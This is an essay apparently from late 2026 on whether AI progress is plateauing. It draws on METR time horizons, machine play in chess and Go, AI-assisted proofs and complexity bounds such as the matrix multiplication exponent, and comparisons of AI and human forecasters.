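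METR's time horizons grow exponentially, but Lewis found that the share of METR's tasks that models complete rises in a nearly straight line, with each additional 6 percentage points corresponding to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. He suggests that the horizons may grow exponentially because people need disproportionately more time as tasks get harder for them. If time horizons measured ability directly, the minor update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would count for more than all earlier progress in AI, because it raised the horizon from 293 minutes to 719.

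Horizons have also grown faster than some forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low.

In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added the much longer tasks that the earlier collection largely lacked. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. It is therefore growing about tenfold each year, nearly as fast as effective compute by Ord's figure. On these tasks, errors have evidently fallen much faster than one would expect from a scaling law for text,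 perhaps because developers now train models directly on work that a program can check.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if human times were systematically overestimated or underestimated.

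AI may perform far worse on real work than METR's trend suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths Naam extrapolates from the trend are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. Naam's figures are good evidence that a week-long horizon does not mean AI can replace an employee for a week. They do not indicate a plateau, because OpenAI's internal horizon was still growing.

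Overall progress may even have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

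### What a plateau would look like

A real plateau would appear on tests that models are still far from completing. On METR's tasks, for example, successive generations of models would have about the same horizon even though the collection included many longer tasks. The horizon for 80 percent success would stop growing too. If it kept growing, models would still be improving by making fewer mistakes, even if they attempted nothing longer. Large new models would have a higher loss than smaller ones had predicted, and their loss would level off well above any reasonable estimate of *E*.

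Effective compute would also have to keep growing during this time. If companies cut their budgets and scores then stopped rising, the scores would be weak evidence of what more compute could have achieved. If a new network design or training method ended the plateau, the limit would have been in the old approach, as it was with pole vault records before fibreglass poles.

Tasks that programs can check showed no such pattern in November 2026. Judgement is harder to assess. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on these tasks is low, but one round of measurements can't show whether it has stopped rising. If several more generations of models did no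 better while their time horizons on software tasks kept growing tenfold a year, Smith's idea of a plateau in judgement would become much more plausible. Even then, the cause could be the training method, as Ord suggests.

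## How far machines have passed humans in games and mathematics

It is easier to study how close people are to the best possible performance in chess and mathematics than in judgement, where nobody knows how good a piece of advice could be. Anyone can check who won a game or whether a formal proof is valid, the best human results are on record, and machines have already surpassed many of them.

### Chess ratings and computing power

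The Elo system predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

The computer scientist Edward Felten used these ratings to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an accelerating pace. Around the start of 2018, he published a graph of chess programs' ratings on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre. The ratings had risen only linearly, or nearly so, for more than 30 years, even though computing power had doubled about every 18 months and the programs' algorithms had also improved exponentially.

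Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. A machine's intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, so after time *T* it would be roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. That is barely faster than a straight line. Between *T* = 100 and *T* = 1,000, it rises 15-fold, while the line rises tenfold. Felten found it very plausible that design works like chess, but he did not claim to know that it does.

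The conclusion depends on the choice of scale. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 Elo points. Twenty doublings, about a millionfold increase, then add 1,000 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by

10^(1,000/400) ≈ 316.

As Ord argued, neither scale is clearly the right one, and we can't tell from the chess record which is more like skill at designing machines. Returns to computing power diminish on both scales, but neither curve has an upper limit. *T* log *T* has no upper limit either, so Felten's argument is about the speed of progress, not its limit.

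### Perfect play and draws

Chess has a ceiling. The game has a finite number of positions, no hidden information and no chance events, so with perfect play on both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Most experts believe the starting position is a draw. If they are right, even an infinitely intelligent player could not beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake.

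When play is nearly perfect, frequent draws keep ratings close together. Suppose a program makes a losing mistake in one game out of 100 against a perfect player and draws the rest. The perfect player scores 50.5 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 3.5 Elo points, so removing every remaining mistake would raise the program's rating by only that much. For this reason, Felten's straight line must eventually flatten, however much computing power developers add. Chess engine testers often start games from unbalanced openings, which produce fewer draws and make small differences in strength visible again.

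A player can be close to perfect on each move and still lose nearly every game. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves and any mistake loses it. Someone who finds a sound move 90 percent of the time gets through a whole game without a mistake with probability

0.9^40 ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percent. A machine that finds a sound move 99.9 percent of the time gets through 96 percent of its games. The machine would win almost always, although on any one move the person is only ten percentage points short of perfection. Win rates alone therefore can't show how much better than people a machine is.

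### Handicaps in chess and Go

A better measure of the distance is the handicap, or how many pieces the stronger side must give up at the start to make the contest even. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander reports that when machines first beat the best humans, a handicap of one pawn was enough to put the humans ahead again. The machines' lead has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. The third pawn is taking slightly longer than the first two did, but Alexander thinks it is too soon to call this a plateau.

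Recorded matches show a similar trend, though their handicaps and time limits vary. In 2007 the program Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each without a pawn, and won 5½–2½. In 2016 Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, 2½–1½. It started two of the games without a pawn, gave up a rook for a knight in another, and gave Nakamura four free moves in the last. More recently, a version of Leela Chess Zero trained to start without a knight has beaten grandmasters with that handicap in fast online games. A knight is conventionally worth three pawns, so 2.4 may be too low for fast games, in which people have little time to avoid mistakes.

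These results depend on human mistakes. A player who starts a knight down would lose to a perfect opponent, so a machine can win from there only if the human gives the advantage back. The handicap therefore shows roughly how much a top player gives away in a game. It is a reasonable minimum for the gap between human and perfect play, but it doesn't show how far machines are from perfect play. Alexander asked Anthropic's model Fable, which estimated that perfect play would be worth three to five pawns against a grandmaster. On that estimate, machines have covered between half and four-fifths of the distance from grandmaster to perfect play, but Alexander could not follow the model's reasoning, so the figure is little more than a guess.

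In Go, a handicap gives the weaker player extra stones on the board at the start. Top professionals normally play one another without a handicap, so two stones is a large lead at that level. In 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. In 2019, Lee Sedol, a former world champion, played his farewell match against the South Korean program HanDol. He won one game and lost another with a two-stone handicap, and lost the game he played without one.

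The programs are not perfect at Go either. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat the leading program KataGo in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones in a pattern it failed to recognise. Researchers had used another program to find this weakness. A program can evidently play Go far better than any human and still make mistakes that an amateur can exploit.

### Proofs that people had not found

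Mathematics has no standard opponent, but it has problems that people have tried to solve for decades. A new proof from the usual axioms shows that the answer followed from those axioms all along and that people had not yet found it.

One such problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Under the hypothesis, the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

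On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

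Alpöge did a good deal of the work on the Riemann proof, which took months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he directed the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one that might allow him to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a crucial suggestion. By contrast, Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a machine can do largely on its own than the Riemann proof, which an expert and a machine produced together.

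People may have missed the Riemann proof partly because of its length. Alpöge reported that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading 20 pages a day, a person would need 34 years to finish. A shorter proof may exist, but nobody has found one.

Length can't explain another failure. When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is, so mathematicians call that line an invariant subspace of the rotation. They wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space also leaves some smaller closed subspace in place. A Hilbert space is a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles, and a bounded linear operator is a rule that moves points without stretching distances by more than a fixed factor. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators that leave no such subspace in place, but only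 on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming that every bounded linear operator on the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space does leave one in place.

In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample by an internal Claude model that proves both papers wrong. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three checkers, all of which accepted it (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The Lean files contain 3,753 lines, and the Riemann proof has about 4,500 times as many. The mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published a step-by-step explanation for human readers. Experts had therefore missed a construction they could understand once they saw it.

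### Matrix multiplication

Neither proof shows how much further mathematicians could go. For some problems about algorithms, mathematicians can settle this with a lower bound, a proof that every possible method needs at least a certain number of steps.

A matrix is a square table of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices together. The usual method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same trick works when the entries are themselves blocks of numbers. Each doubling of *n* then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as *n* raised to the power

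log 7 / log 2 ≈ 2.81.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach. It must be at least 2, because the answer has *n*^2 entries. The table shows what different exponents mean for large matrices.

| Method | Exponent | Increase in work when *n* grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 1,000 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 640 times |
| Record before OpenAI's work | 2.3712 | 235 times |
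| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 178 times |
| Limit that many researchers expected | 2 | 100 times |

By 2026 human progress seemed to have almost stopped. The last two records before OpenAI's, 2.371339 and 2.371177, differed by 0.00016. OpenAI's result lowered the exponent by about 750 times that amount.

The old plateau came from the method, as most records since 1990 had used refinements of one technique, the laser method. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, cites a 2015 proof by Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall that even broad generalisations of this technique could not get the exponent below about 2.3078. Researchers therefore already knew that the technique was limited, but they did not know how low the exponent could go. Anyone extrapolating from the records would have predicted that progress would stop near 2.37.

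Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a simpler proof of OpenAI's bound. It starts with a way of multiplying one polynomial, an expression such as 3 + 2*z* + *z*^2, by many others. The method multiplies it by differences between neighbouring polynomials and then adds up the results with suitable shifts. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a gap with room for part of another product. In this way, *c* multiplications yield *c* + 2 useful outputs. Pass applies the trick repeatedly and converts it into a method for matrices whose exponent can be arbitrarily close to

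(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

The formula gives 2.367 for *c* = 10, already better than the old record, then 2.261 for *c* = 100 and 2.251 for *c* = 1,000. It never goes below 9/4, or 2.25, however large *c* becomes, and other mathematicians proved that this kind of argument can't do better.

Another technique might still have reached an exponent of 2, as many researchers hoped. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can beat 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If a faster algorithm existed, it could be used repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than a separate theorem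 allows. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version of the proof, and two checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

The bound holds for matrices of every size *n* from 2 up, not only very large ones. A circuit of arithmetic operations needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For *n* = 10,000 that is 500 million, five times the number of entries in the answer.

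In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that the lower bound shocked him more than the value 9/4. He had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. He also recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer was 2. Only about a third of the gap between the old record and 2 could be closed, so experts can evidently overestimate the room for improvement as well as underestimate it.

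The faster method has no practical use yet. Pass calls it "galactic", because it takes so many extra steps that it would be faster only for unimaginably large matrices. Engineers could also build faster chips without contradicting the lower bound, which limits the number of arithmetic operations but not the time each one takes.

### The Fourier transform and other bounds

Computers use the Fourier transform to split a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. Researchers had long wondered whether the log *N* factor was necessary.

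In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that was very slightly faster than the old one. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives its running time as *N* times the logarithm raised to the power 0.9999999999999, and doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. For a million samples, it would reduce the work by about three parts in ten trillion, so this result alone would suggest that the old method was almost perfect.

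In November OpenAI proved that the minimum is about *N* times the square root of log *N*. For a million samples, the logarithm (in base 2) is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, although these figures ignore constant factors that could cancel the gain in practice. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result applies to linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two available values, with any constants as weights. The proof gives a faster method and a lower bound that matches it up to very small extra powers of the logarithm. It doesn't rule out a faster method that also uses other operations, such as multiplying two values together.

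Researchers thought they had reached the limit for multiplying whole numbers, but they had no proof. David Harvey helped discover a method that takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps for two *n*-digit numbers, and most experts believed that nobody could do better. OpenAI's October release included a slightly faster method. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) contrasts it with the other results in the release, which he jokes "were at least supposed to be true". Nobody has proved a lower bound that matches the new method, so we don't know how much faster multiplication could get.

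Sometimes the best known method is far from the proved limit. The permanent of a matrix is like the determinant but without minus signs. If the rows of a two-by-two matrix are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant is easy to compute even for large matrices, but in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The best known method takes about 2^*n* steps, and Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this is far more than either proof requires. People and machines could both be a long way from the best algorithm, or the current one could already be close to it.

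### Easy checking and large searches

Games and formal mathematics are unusually easy to practise. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing five games a day some 2,700 years. A trainee surgeon can't practise on millions of patients. Readers of Alexander's draft objected that chess is unusual in this way. He agreed that this affects how easily developers can build such systems in other fields, but said it doesn't change what chess shows about how close the best humans are to optimal play.

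Alexander is right about this. Human players played by the same rules as the machines, and mathematicians could always check one another's proofs. If people had been near the limit of skill in Go, a program could not have gone so far past them, however much it practiced.

Checking affects how well the results carry over to other work, even within mathematics. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error. None had a formal proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof, so the successful check did not show whether the written argument was correct. A system that depends on a checker to catch its mistakes may do much worse on a business plan or a diagnosis, which can't be checked this way.

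Machines win partly by judging which moves are worth considering, and not, as another objection holds, only by trying more possibilities. If each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are roughly 10^118 ways to play 40 moves each, far too many for any computer to examine. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish in 2018 while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second.

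OpenAI's mathematical results also took less computing than one might expect. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* that each selected result used about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, a paid service that lets a model think for longer. The model received about 4,000 questions and produced 375 families of results, a success rate of about 9 percent if each family answered one question. Even if every failure also took three hours, the average would be 32 hours of computing per success.

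The cost of an earlier batch is less clear. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took the cost to be less than $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI did not say how many attempts had failed. OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, seems to put the total for all ten at roughly $2,000. Either sum is small compared with the salary of a mathematician who works on one problem for years.

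Even if machines relied mostly on making more attempts, people would still have been short of the limit, because a faster algorithm that a machine finds on its thousandth attempt was also there for human researchers to find. The number of attempts matters more in fields where each one is slow or expensive. A model that fails on ten questions for every one it answers is very useful when a program can discard the failures within hours, but it would be much less useful if each failure were a drug trial lasting several years.

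## How far prediction and persuasion can improve

Unlike chess, elections involve chance events, so even the best forecasts will have some irreducible error. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do little better than trained forecasters, who they think are already near that limit. They expect similarly little gain in persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Testing the forecasting claim requires separating unavoidable errors from those caused by missing knowledge or poor reasoning.

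### Chance and missing knowledge

Researchers often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (1 − 0.8)^2 = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8^2 = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

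Suppose an event has a true probability of 70 percent. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3^2 + 0.3 × 0.7^2 = 0.21.

Someone who gives a different probability *q* can expect

0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)^2.

If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.21 comes from chance and 0.04 from the forecaster's error.

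Some of what looks like chance may really be missing knowledge. Suppose the favourite wins 70 percent of a large group of elections. Local newspapers and polls would reveal that the favourite's chance was 90 percent in six elections out of ten and 40 percent in the other four. Someone who says 70 percent every time can expect a score of 0.21. For someone who has read everything, the expected score is

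0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.15.

So 0.06 of the apparent chance error came from not reading enough.

Both forecasters in this example are well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their forecasts imply. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster has reached the limit. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. That bias is reducible error, because forecasters could correct for it.

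Luck also makes it hard to tell good forecasters apart. Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions by superforecasters, compared them with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, for both possible results in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If the Democrat won there, the superforecasters would score 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters were ahead either way, but the Alaska result alone would change their score by at least as much as their lead.

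### Sports, films and geopolitics

Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues (2010) found that prediction markets had only a small advantage over simple statistical models. The markets' error was about 3 percent lower than the models' for American football games and 6 percent lower for films' box office revenue. The football model used only home advantage and the teams' win-loss records. The film model used the number of screens showing a film and how often people searched for it online. If traders with money at stake can hardly beat such crude models, perhaps little of the remaining error is avoidable.

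Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that sports are designed to be unpredictable. Leagues cap salaries and share out new players to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. Telling a model which teams were playing and how good their records were improved its accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. The extra knowledge of traders in the market added another 0.4 points, half as much.

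Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by looking separately at games between a winning team and a losing team, which made up 37 percent of their data. In those games, the typical error was 13.0 points for the best market and 13.5 for the simple model, so the market's advantage was still small. Alexander also had an AI system repeat the football study with recent market prices. It reported almost the same result even though betting had become far heavier, but he could not follow its reasoning or vouch for it. Sports forecasting may well be close to its limit.

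Forecasters have beaten chance by more in geopolitics than in sports. Always saying 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. The sports markets lowered the score by 0.04, to about 0.21. On geopolitical questions, professional forecasters on Metaculus lowered it by 0.13, to about 0.12, which is roughly three times the improvement that the sports result would suggest was possible.

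Part of that difference comes from easy questions. Almost anyone can predict that the United States will not bomb Canada next month, whereas even the best football team sometimes loses to the worst. The comparison shows that geopolitical questions are more predictable than football games, but to learn how much of the remaining 0.12 is chance, researchers would need to know whether better-informed forecasters could lower it.

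### Three guesses at the maximum

Alexander tried to estimate how good forecasting could get. He used a scale based on Metaculus results, on which the average person scores about 0, professional forecasters about 35, and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, which he treats as the world's best forecasting team, scores between 40 and 50. He then supposed that the best possible AI would beat the best people by a margin as large as some earlier advance in forecasting or chess.

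| Assumed size of the AI's improvement | Maximum score | Average forecast for events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction market's gain over a simple model | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's gain over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| The gap between top human and perfect chess | 85 | 62% |

The last column covers events that happen after a market of skilled forecasters gives them a 50 percent chance. For the chess estimate, Alexander assumed that top human play is three pawns short of perfect. He estimated that this gap is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he used three times Samotsvety's lead over other professionals.

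An improvement of 4 to 12 percentage points sounds modest, but the averages hide larger changes in individual forecasts. Suppose an AI can sort events that the market puts at 50 percent into two equal groups, with chances of 75 and 25 percent. Three-quarters of the events that happen will come from the likelier group, so the AI's average forecast for them is

0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 25 = 62.5 percent.

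An AI with a score of 85 could therefore take events that the best human forecasters give a 50 percent chance and sort them into groups with chances of roughly 75 and 25 percent. A score of 56 corresponds to chances of about 64 and 36 percent.

These estimates are very rough. Alexander guessed some of the reference points and used AI for part of the arithmetic. The figure of 50 for Samotsvety comes from the team's own account of its record, and a reviewer thought 40 more realistic. At 40, Samotsvety's lead over professionals would be 5 points instead of 15, and the estimate of 65 would fall to 45. None of the three comparisons measures how predictable world events are. Alexander still thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

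### AI against the best forecasters

We would see a plateau at the human level if AI caught up with the best forecasters and then stopped improving. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases, such as those on economic statistics or armed conflicts. In late 2025 the best AI was 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters, which is about a year's progress at the rate reported in the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

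The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

However, the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that today's AI models are answering completely different questions from those the superforecasters answered. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, but he is right that a direct contest would be better evidence.

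Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters can see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, so their similar scores may partly reflect how closely both followed the market.

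Metaculus avoids these problems by giving people and AI the same new questions and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. The organisers combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same for ten bots that had done best on other questions. If the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the bots' score is

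100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score below zero means the bots did worse than the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025 they averaged −20, the score they would get if they gave about 49 percent to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 60 percent. According to Metaculus, the bots' average had improved to −1.25 by spring 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

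The summer result was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the bots, equivalent to giving a probability of 59.8 percent where the professionals gave 60. The difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, compared with nine in spring.

If people and bots score equally well but their forecasts differ, the tie doesn't mean that both have reached the limit. If one forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance and another gives it 80, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while a forecast of 70 percent would have scored 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.50, and 70 percent would have scored 0.49. Averaging two forecasts always improves on the average of their scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts.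 If tied people and bots typically differ by 20 points, combining their forecasts would lower the score by 0.01, so some of their error is avoidable. Metaculus found that combining the top two bots gave better results than the top bot alone, which suggests that the best bot in spring 2026 had not reached the limit.

People also claim to have made large profits by using AI to find mistakes in market prices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. This is compatible with nobody clearly beating the price on ForecastBench, because a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong. But traders who lose money rarely talk about it at conferences, and the founder did not expect to repeat his success because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits.

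The bots have also had most of their success on questions about whether something will happen. People making decisions often need conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that in November experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters. AI may therefore have room to improve at forecasting even if its scores on ordinary questions soon level off.

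### When forecasters missed the speed of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress provide good evidence that skilled forecasters make avoidable errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

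AI's progress in mathematics was even more surprising. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the seven that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

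One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. Even a long series of misses in the same direction could come from a single piece of bad luck, because test scores, revenue and mathematical results all depend on how fast AI improves. But the AI experts made smaller errors over the same period, which makes chance a less likely explanation and suggests that superforecasters could have done better with knowledge that was already available.

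Todd also identifies two mistakes in his reasoning. Progress sped up in 2024 and the faster trend continued, but many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He treated a rise in test scores from 2 to 4 percent more like a rise from 10 to 12 percent, although on the curve that AI progress was following, it was as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. His forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, so more careful thinking could reduce at least some of his error.

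Expecting faster progress would not have been enough to make forecasts accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, predicted very rapid change. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent. The AI forecasters' low estimate for a Millennium Problem shows that a machine can match superforecasters on ordinary questions and still share their mistakes.

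### Chaos and the limits of weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied case of a limit on prediction. The atmosphere is chaotic, but if errors doubled every day at every scale, each halving of the initial error would add a day to the forecast. There would then be no limit to how far ahead we could forecast.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real situation could be worse, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms. Suppose that measuring features 1,000 kilometres wide gives five days of useful forecasts, and that each halving of the width adds only 60 percent as much time as the one before. Even infinitely fine measurements would then give no more than

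5 + 3 + 1.8 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days.

The numbers are only an illustration, but a ceiling of this kind would apply to any forecaster, however intelligent.

Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for forecasting daily weather at about two weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this by running detailed weather models from almost identical starting conditions and measuring how quickly the results diverged. They found about the same limit outside the tropics. They estimated that reducing today's errors in starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, so forecasters had not yet reached the limit.

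Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week figure using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They had the model forecast the weather of 2020 and compared its forecasts with what happened. They worked backwards from the errors to find small changes in the starting conditions that would have made each forecast more accurate. With those changes, errors ten days ahead fell by 86 percent on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

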